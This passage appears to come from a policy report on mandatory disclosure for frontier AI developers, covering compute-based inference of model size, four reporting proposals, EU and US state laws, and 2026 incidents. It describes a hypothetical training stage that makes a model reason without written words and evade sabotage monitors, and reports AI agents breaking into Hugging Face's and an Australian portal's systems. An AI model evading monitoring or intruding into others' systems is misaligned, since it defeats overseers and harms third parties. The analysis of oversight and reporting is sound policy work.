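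Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The timing of the safety case follows *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, which suggests that developers write a new risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

### Working out one figure from the others

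A developer that publishes several rough figures may reveal a more precise one. Outsiders can use the earlier formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is model size and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Predicting the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations.

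Suppose a developer discloses that it used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³). Anyone can then calculate

N ≈ C ÷ 6D = 3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹¹,

or about 330 billion weights. The estimate becomes less precise if the developer rounds the figures, gives ranges or leaves one out.

| What the developer discloses | Model size that outsiders can infer |
|---|---|
| Exact compute and exact data | 330 billion weights |
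| Compute to one significant figure, data to two | 270–400 billion |
| Compute to one significant figure, data as 10–30 trillion tokens | 140–580 billion |
| Compute as 10²⁵–10²⁶ FLOP, data as 10–30 trillion tokens | 56 billion–1.7 trillion |
| Exact compute, no data figure | 160–500 billion, assuming 20–200 tokens per weight |

If a developer leaves out the data figure, outsiders can still estimate it by guessing the ratio of tokens to weights from common practice. But their guess may be wrong, whereas the ranges in the other rows follow from the developer's own figures.

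Under the proposed duty, the public would see the compute and data figures in the third row and a band for model size. If that band is 300 billion to 1 trillion weights, readers can combine it with the inferred range and conclude that the model has between 300 and 580 billion. They can also narrow the data band, because a model with at least 300 billion weights could not have trained on more than about 19 trillion tokens with that much compute. A regulator therefore has to choose the bands together.

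In this case the leak is fairly harmless. A rival might like to know that the developer used about 45 tokens per weight, rather than the 20 recommended by the Chinchilla rule, but it could infer from the published bands only that the ratio was between 17 and 65.

Dates can reveal how many chips a developer has. If the run lasted 90 days and each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the developer needed about 9,600 chips. If it published only that the run started in the first quarter and ended in the second, outsiders could work out only that it had at least about 4,800. Someone who knows the number of chips in a data centre can also use the dates to estimate the compute.

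### Where the rule fails

For a sparse model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, the formula gives the active size, not the full size. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives a training compute of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if N is the active size, but using the full size would give an answer 18 times too high. If the model in the worked example used a tenth of its weights per token, its active size would be 330 billion and its full size 3.3 trillion.

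Repeated data can also mislead. If the developer collected 5 trillion tokens and trained on all of them three times, the correct figure for the formula is 15 trillion. An outsider who used 5 trillion would conclude that the model had a trillion weights.

The rule also fails for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can be trained on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, and training on it takes another six. If the developer trains on every attempt, the total is eight. If it discards three-quarters of them, the total is 14 for each token it trains on. If a third of the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP went to reinforcement learning, but the 15 trillion tokens cover only the earlier training, the model would have about 220 billion active weights.

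The regulator therefore needs separate compute figures for each stage of training, a token count that includes repeats, and the model's active and total parameter counts. The public could receive only the combined compute figure, which would make it harder for rivals to infer the model's size but also harder for other outsiders to compare developers.

### Four proposals compared

Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, but both thought the public knew too little to debate such laws properly. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they proposed that developers report when they reach a major new capability, but not how they achieved it. Developers would also publish the goals they train models to follow and a safety case, which would not need a regulator's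 approval. The fourth measure was legal protection for whistleblowers.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses on confidential reporting. Only governments would receive details of architecture, compute, data and training techniques. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contributed reports. Access to other developers' information would give a developer a reason to join a voluntary scheme. This incentive would matter less under a legal duty to report, but a government could still use it to attract foreign developers that the law did not cover.

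Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (July 2025) would require large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a model, a system card. It would exempt smaller companies, with possible cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Anthropic argued in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that requiring these disclosures by law would stop developers from withdrawing them as models became more powerful.

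*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 26 October 2026) reports on a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) that would give the US government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), explains in detail how such reporting could work. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had automated their research. The reports would rely mainly on measures an auditor can check, such as the share of compute devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs a person had examined, with developers' own estimates of the labour saved only as a supplement.

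| Item | Ball and Kokotajlo | Kolt and colleagues | Anthropic (2025) | ARI (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and data | Not included | Government only, for current and upcoming runs | Not included | Compute helps decide which developers the rules cover |
| Model size and run dates | Not included | Not listed separately | Not included | Not included |
| Capability results | Public, when the developer first observes a major capability | Government, participating developers and experts | Public summary at deployment | Public at release; government tests internal models too |
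| Share of research done by AI | Not included | Not included | Not included | Government every quarter, and within four business days of a material change |
| Safety findings | Public, as part of the safety case | Government, participating developers and experts | Public summary at deployment | Prompt incident reports to government; regular public risk reports |
| Safety case | Public, with redactions | Risk assessments instead | Public safety framework instead | Public safety framework that must meet federal standards |
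| Architecture and training settings | Public training goals only | Government only | Not included | Not listed |
| Training code and weights | Not included | Not included | Not included | Not included |

The main disagreement is over who should receive the information. Ball and Kokotajlo would have developers tell the public a good deal about models that nobody outside the company has used. Kolt and colleagues would have developers tell the government much more, but they don't propose routine public reports and left open how soon developers should report. Anthropic's framework doesn't require a developer to publish a card for a model that stays inside the company, which is a serious gap if the most dangerous models are never released. The framework would, usefully, require developers to identify and briefly justify each redaction.

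Ball and Kokotajlo would let each developer's own safety plan define a major capability, so a developer could delay reporting by setting a high threshold. Under ARI's proposal, the regulator would decide whether those safety plans were adequate. But ARI would publish summaries of the automation filings only where they concern safety, evaluation and oversight, and a government report that combines figures from all developers. The combined figures would not show whether one company was pulling far ahead. Publishing a band for each company a quarter late would help show this, although a move from the 10–25% band to the next would reveal that the company had probably just passed 25%.

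None of the four would publish training compute. A bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives would make it public, along with detailed summaries of training data sources, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. Its sponsors mainly want users to be able to tell whether a model is accurate and unbiased. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that goes beyond its 2025 proposal by adding compulsory testing and independent evaluation. The bill would also let the government block a model, with a judge's approval, if there were an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage.

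### Public thresholds and confidential tests

Companies need to know in advance what they have to report, but a regulator may have good reasons to hide how it tests their models. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, suggests export controls as a precedent. For decades, US rules have set public thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer hardware performance, for products with military uses. A company could work out its obligations from these numbers while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

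A disclosure law could state publicly the size of training run that triggers a report, the kinds of capability that count as major, and the deadlines. The regulator would keep its test questions confidential, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen might also be useful to an attacker.

The US government has kept much more than its test questions secret. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release but had not published it, so outsiders could not tell what standards companies had to meet. Neither the companies nor the government had to release the results, or even reveal which companies had taken part.

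Compute is a weaker threshold than the length of an encryption key. De Mooy calls it a screen, not a definition of risk, because developers can keep a run just under the limit or improve a model cheaply after the main training. ARI's proposal would cover only developers that have started a training run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent $100 million on training in the past year. The model in the worked example used less than a third of that compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year from now. ARI therefore proposes that the regulator review the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities.

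### A cheap method that weakens oversight

Suppose a developer adds a new training stage that costs only 5% of the original training compute. The model then completes 60% of a set of difficult AI research tasks, up from 25%. But it now does much of its reasoning without written words, and monitoring software catches only 40% of deliberately planted sabotage attempts, down from 90%. (These figures are invented.)

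The published compute figure would not reveal the change, because the total rises only from 3 × 10²⁵ to 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which still rounds to 3 × 10²⁵. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that a federal task force is considering mandatory reporting after several incidents, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during tests. A duty to report incidents would not cover the change either, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

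The four proposals would also produce different results:

- Ball and Kokotajlo would have the public hear about the new capability, and a revised safety case would have to deal with the weaker monitoring.
- Kolt and colleagues would have the government learn the technique, with no set deadline.
- Anthropic's 2025 framework would require no system card until the developer deployed the model.
- ARI would require a confidential filing within four business days if the method materially increased the automation of research. A method that mainly improved the model's biology skills would not trigger that filing, though the developer's safety framework might require a separate notice. A smaller developer that had never started a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have to file at all.

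The duty to report should instead depend on test results. Either a large rise in capability or a large fall in the share of sabotage that monitors catch would trigger a report.

| Deadline | Recipient | What the developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Four business days after confirming the results | Regulator | Both sets of results, who is using the model and for what, and any limits on its use |
| Before wider internal use | Regulator | A new safety case and access to inspect the method on the company's premises |
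| 30 days | Vetted researchers | The monitoring results and supervised access to the model, but not the method |
| 30 days, or up to 90 if defenders need longer | Public | The capability result and the fact that monitoring has become less reliable |
| Six months | Public | The training compute and the quarter in which the run ended |

A developer could put off the first deadline by never repeating its test, so the four days should start no later than two weeks after the first result. The new safety case matters most because the old one relied on software that no longer catches most sabotage. Until the regulator has read the new one, the developer should let only the people testing the model use it.

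Other developers need a warning, but a detailed one would reveal the method. Kolt and colleagues recognise that information about how a developer controls a model can also reveal how it trains the model. The regulator could ask every developer to repeat its monitoring tests after each major change in training, without explaining why. Developers would also have to describe their plans before large training runs and report large changes in capability. If a second company's report showed that it had found the same method, the regulator could give that company the full warning without revealing anything new about the method.

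The public would hear about the capability before learning how little compute the training stage had used, because a large gain from almost no extra compute is the best clue that a new method exists. The option of a 90-day delay is meant to give defenders time to prepare. Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* recommends that Congress fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, to receive reports of dangerous new capabilities, so that defenders have as much time as possible before the information becomes public. If the new model were also much better at breaking into computers, software companies could use the delay to fix vulnerabilities in their products.

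None of this would stop the developer from using the model recklessly, so the regulator would need some power to act on the report. ARI would let senior officials halt internal use at once if there was a risk of severe harm, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

### Do general parameters reveal too little about danger?

Critics can fairly object that training compute and model size are very weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous. In the case above, the old and new models would have the same published compute figure. A small model trained on data about pathogens could be more dangerous than a large one with good safeguards.

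These figures can still help a regulator decide which developers to examine and when to ask questions. If a developer's test scores jump while its compute barely changes, officials have a reason to ask about new methods. But a duty that covered only compute, size, data and dates would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the value of mandatory disclosure has to come from capability results, safety findings and the safety case.

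Capability results have weaknesses too. Charnock and colleagues recommend two tests of AI research and programming skills, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but warn that the best models may soon score too high for the tests to measure further progress. They also cite Anthropic's report that its staff became four times as productive on average with a model called Mythos Preview. Research may have sped up by less than that, since staff may have spent the time saved on less useful work or on waiting for experiments. A regulator would have to update the tests regularly and define carefully how it measures AI's contribution.

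A duty to disclose test results may also lead some developers to test less rigorously, as Kolt and colleagues note, so the law would need to specify a minimum set of tests. ARI would also protect developers from penalties merely for truthful disclosure, though they could still face consequences for the underlying conduct.

### Does a headline result tell rivals where to look?

In the earlier example of a secret training method, announcing only the result cut the secret's expected life from 10.0 months to 5.7. Delaying the announcement recovers only part of that loss. With the same invented probabilities, the secret would last 6.1 months on average with a one-month delay, 6.8 with a three-month delay and 7.6 with a six-month delay. The 30-day delay therefore offers the developer little commercial protection and mainly gives the regulator and defenders time to act.

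Keeping the developer anonymous would not help it much. Ball and Kokotajlo suggested that a government body could announce a new capability without naming the company that developed it. This might protect the company's reputation, but rivals would still learn that somebody had succeeded. With so few frontier developers, they could often guess who it was.

Charnock and colleagues worry that some disclosures would make developers race harder. If one company revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing to internal use, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would send such figures to regulators, or to auditors under a confidentiality agreement, if even a general summary revealed too much. The proposed duty treats the detailed figures on AI's share of research the same way.

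Companies already announce many of their best results, so a duty to disclose would add a burden mainly for capabilities they would otherwise have kept hidden until launch or never announced. Those capabilities are also the most useful to a small group that wants to gain power unobserved.

Some results would still be too dangerous to publish after 90 days. If a model found an easy new way to make a pathogen, even a short summary might help attackers find it. The regulator should be able to keep such a result confidential, but it could publish the number of exceptions each year and how long they lasted, so that legislators could see whether officials were granting them rarely or to any company that asked. De Mooy recommends publishing similar statistics on the government's reviews of new models.

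## What existing laws make developers disclose

Legislators have already enacted parts of the duty described in the previous section. Four laws apply most directly to frontier developers in Europe and the United States. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 were in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the four requires developers to publish their training compute, and only the AI Act gives officials an express right to see the figure.

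### The EU's technical file

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, but for models already on the market by then, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 53 requires the developer to keep technical documentation, but the developer has to hand it over only if a national regulator or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. Under Annex XI, the documentation must cover nearly all the general parameters, such as model size, training compute, training time, and the amount and origin of the data. It must also include evaluation results, the architecture, the training methods and the main design choices, so officials can demand much of the information about how the model was made. If the documents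 don't settle whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to it, including its source code.

The public gets a summary of the training content. In the Commission's template, developers list the main kinds of data, the large public datasets and the most heavily used websites. They also report the amount of text, but only by choosing one of three very broad bands. The highest is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a developer that trained on 15 trillion tokens would tick the same box as one that trained on 100 trillion.

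The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission publishes a list of these models, so outsiders can usually infer that a listed model's training compute exceeded the threshold. Developers of listed models must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 adds detail. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

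### Three American state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

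A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides when a model is dangerous, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve this purpose. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

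The developer writes its own framework, so it largely decides how much there is to summarise. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes quickly. Companies design and disclose their own practices, and government bodies check their claims. The report concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure officials hear enough about serious incidents.

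Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, but it does not have to make the summary public. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law close to California's. It adopted the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The limit is $1 million for a developer's first violation, where the original act allowed $10 million, and $3 million for later violations, where it allowed $30 million.

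The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. A developer must describe its practices "in detail" and can depart from the three-month schedule only if the state agrees. It must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and name its major owners. The office may add reporting or publication requirements by rule, so New York could come to require much more than California without passing another law, though it could also leave this power unused.

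Illinois went furthest with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies annual independent audits as the main requirement it adds to those in the other two laws. The audits and the framework requirement begin in January 2028. The senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

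The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, along with any other material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require the auditor to read the material at the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

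The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and its own framework, and also assesses its internal controls. A developer with a weak framework could pass. State officials also receive the redacted report, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees all the evidence.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard, because the largest developers operate in all of them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of a wider consensus around published safety frameworks.

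| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Who has duties | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California |
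| To the public | Summary of training content, at market release | Safety framework; transparency report at each deployment | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report every year |
| To officials | Technical documentation, on request; notice within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP | Summary of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | Same as California, plus an ownership statement every two years | Same as California, plus an ownership statement every year and the redacted audit report |
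| Incident reports | To officials, without undue delay | To officials within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | To officials within 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Redactions | Public summary may protect trade secrets; officials must keep the file confidential | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal duties; the developer must explain each redaction as far as it safely can | Same as California | Same as California, including in the audit report |
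| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |

Because the laws set different thresholds, they would treat the model in the previous section's worked example differently. It took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the EU would presume that it posed systemic risk, but none of the three state laws would cover it.

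The revenue test leaves a different gap. A well-funded laboratory could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and use it only for its own research. With no sales, it would not have to publish a framework or send any state a summary of its internal risks. It would have to report a critical incident, but the main penalties in all three state laws apply only to large developers, so the state could not use them to fine it for failing to report. This is close to the secret project that Kokotajlo fears, although the leading companies of 2026 all have far too much revenue to qualify for this exemption.

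The fines are small for those companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that only just counts as large. By contrast, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million under the EU's rules.

### Which results can stay secret

The next table sorts the duties by the kind of information they cover.

| Kind of information | What the public receives | What only officials receive |
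|---|---|---|
| General parameters | EU: kinds of training data and amounts in broad bands. States: release date, languages and types of output | EU: model size, compute, training time and details of the data, on request |
| Research results | States: summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for deployed models | EU: evaluation results, on request. States: summaries of risk assessments for internal use |
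| Risk practices | States: safety frameworks and changes to them. Illinois: redacted audits | EU: testing methods for systemic-risk models, on request |
| Incidents | States: anonymised annual summaries | Individual reports, under all four laws |

The public therefore learns most about risk practices. It learns much less about what the models are, or what their developers have discovered. (California has one more duty on data. A separate law, AB 2013, has since January 2026 required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, with sizes in general ranges.)

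A developer can lawfully keep several important kinds of research result from the public under all four laws:

- the test scores of a model that it uses internally but has not deployed
- the share of its research that AI systems carry out
- a new training method, however much it improves the model
- evidence that its monitoring software has become less reliable, unless this belongs in the risk summary for a deployed model
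- scientific discoveries such as OpenAI's mathematical proofs, and how the model made them

Officials might learn some of this. A state would learn about a powerful internal model if the developer assessed its catastrophic risk, but the developer's summary of that assessment need not include test scores. The file required under the EU's AI Act covers training methods and evaluations, but the Act excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market.

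In the previous section's invented case, a cheap training stage made a model more capable but harder to monitor. Even if the model were large enough for the state laws to apply, California would receive at most a confidential summary, up to three months later on the normal schedule. The public would hear nothing until deployment. The developer could then mention in a sentence of its system card that the model had become harder to monitor, or leave this out if its framework did not treat it as part of a catastrophic-risk assessment.

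However, the developer could not legally lie about this. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The developer might take no legal risk by saying nothing about its monitors, but it would take one by saying they worked as well as ever.

### Federal reporting since 2023

The United States briefly required some developers to report general facts about training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights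 and how the models performed in safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The three state laws use the same 10²⁶ threshold to determine which developers they cover, but they do not require those developers to report training plans in advance.

In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409. De Mooy explains that the order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The White House has kept the resulting framework secret. Participation is voluntary, because an executive order can't create a new legal duty unless an existing statute allows it.

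The government has other ways to apply pressure, though. De Mooy reports that during the eight weeks officials worked on the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. About 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models, under criteria nobody outside the process could read. A company that values its release dates may not regard such a review as optional, but the public gains very little from it either way.

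Congress is considering several bills. De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems and again uses the 10²⁶ threshold. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, reported on 16 September that senators were also considering a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask companies for evidence of their precautions. The House bill from the previous section, which would make training compute public, would come closest to a duty to publish general parameters.

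In mid-September, CNA found no broad federal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Later in the autumn, a federal task force was still considering mandatory reports. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

A federal law could also reduce disclosure. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, reports that the White House published a policy framework in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would override state AI laws. Congress had already rejected two attempts to override them. If a third attempt succeeded and the national standard contained no disclosure rules, most of the non-European duties in the table would no longer apply to developers.

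California and New York may let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois offers a broader exemption from its act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

### Telling the government and telling the public

Confidential reports help only if officials have the staff to understand them and the power to respond. California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models to staff with a specific need to know, and it can pass incident reports to the governor, legislators or federal agencies. But SB 53 doesn't give the office power to stop a developer from using a model. The attorney general can sue a developer for failing to file a report or follow its own safety framework, but not simply because a model is dangerous.

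The state laws exempt individual incident reports from public records requests, so outside researchers, customers and rival developers cannot read them. They will get anonymised summaries instead. The first are due in California from January 2027, in New York from 2028 and in Illinois by 2029. A summary can show that incidents are becoming more common, but it is unlikely to explain why a particular safeguard failed.

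The whistleblower rules also favour reporting to the government. California and Illinois protect certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger, but these provisions don't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. They cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another role who found a problem would have to rely on more general employment law. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

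Confidential reporting offers little protection if the danger comes from the government itself. Shortly after Trump signed the June order, the administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy.

### Who learned of the 2026 incidents, and when

OpenAI's agents reached other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. The July dates below come from the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, and from press coverage of it.

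| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent reaches a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents reach Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and says so publicly later that month |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on the Hugging Face incident |
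| 10 September | The Australian government receives a report of the June incident |

The public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face four days before OpenAI learned that its own agents had probably done it. In the Australian case, the government learned of the event between 72 and 101 days after it happened.

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time of the Hugging Face incident, but Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that it did not cover the incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls this a mistake. If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to inform the Office of Emergency Services by 4 August, 15 days after the incident's discovery on 20 July.

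The reason is the definition of a "critical safety incident". A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack by a model counts if it causes catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face incident was the kind of event the definition covers, but it did far too little harm to qualify.

OpenAI might still have had to report under one other clause, which doesn't require an injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The clause excludes tests designed to produce such behaviour. That exclusion may not apply here, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company. But getting past a control is not necessarily deception, so a company's lawyers could reasonably advise that it had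 no duty to report. The clause is badly drafted for its purpose, because it leaves the duty to report in doubt even after hundreds of agents have attacked another company.

The vetoed SB 1047 would probably have done better. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Developers would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours. New York and Illinois have adopted the 72-hour deadline, but it would have made no difference here because they copied the definition in California's enacted law.

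If OpenAI reassessed the risks of internal use after the incident, it may have had to mention the incident in its next quarterly summary to California. That summary could have arrived as late as October, and the law keeps it confidential.

Whether EU law required disclosure depends partly on which models the agents were running, because the AI Act excludes tests on models that have not reached the market. For models already on the market, the code of practice gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after the attack.

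General American law adds little. CNA explains that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but OpenAI was not a listed company in July. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. These state laws mainly bind the organisation that held the data, which in this case would be Hugging Face, and don't generally require the developer of an intruding agent to report the breach.

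The same problem is more serious in the Australian case. Australia's data-breach scheme also puts the duty to report on the organisation that holds the personal information, and an agency can't report an intrusion it has not noticed. California's law would require a report only if the incident met the same narrow definition, and the report would go to an office in California. If OpenAI knew what had happened in June, it could apparently wait until September without breaking any of the four AI laws. If it found out only in early September, it reported quickly, and the failure was in its monitoring.

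None of the four laws expressly requires a developer whose AI agents have entered someone else's system to warn the system's owner. That warning may be the most useful disclosure, because it lets the owner close the security gap and check for damage, and it reveals nothing about how the developer built its model.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would extend the law to the stage at which the Hugging Face incident occurred. But as OpenAI worded it, the proposal only requires monitoring, so legislators would have to add who must be told of the findings, and how soon.

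## Do disclosure duties change what developers do?

A duty to report, even a well-drafted one, makes a catastrophe less likely only if it changes what developers do. This usually requires that the developer makes the report, the report is true, someone able to judge it reads it, and that person can make the developer change course.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer reports 90% of serious faults, 70% of those reports are accurate, and a competent person reads half of the accurate ones and can force a change in 20% of the cases they read. Then 6.3% of serious faults lead to a change (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2). Reporting every fault would raise that only to 7%, while forcing a change in 30% of cases instead of 20% would raise it to about 9.5%. Adding ten percentage points helps most at the step with the lowest rate, which here is forcing a change, but the laws in force concentrate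 on getting reports made.

A developer may also fix a fault to avoid having to report it, and this effect doesn't depend on anyone reading the disclosures. It could be large, but it is hard to observe.

### Do developers publish what they promised?

Developers have not always kept voluntary promises. According to Transformer, in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Google had promised the White House a report on every significant new model. The promise may not have required publication on launch day, but for weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model's safety.

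Legal deadlines seem to have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

The responses to AB 2013, California's law on training data, varied more. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compared them soon after the law took effect. OpenAI posted a short, very general document. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, though it admitted that its data may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every required item. xAI sued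 to block the law, arguing that it destroyed trade secrets and compelled speech. The researchers judged none of the published documents specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

Developers can also change a promise after publishing it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the duty or how binding it was. In 64% of material changes, a reader of the developer's own account would not have learned that the commitment had changed and in which direction. In 30%, the account did not even mention the general type of commitment.

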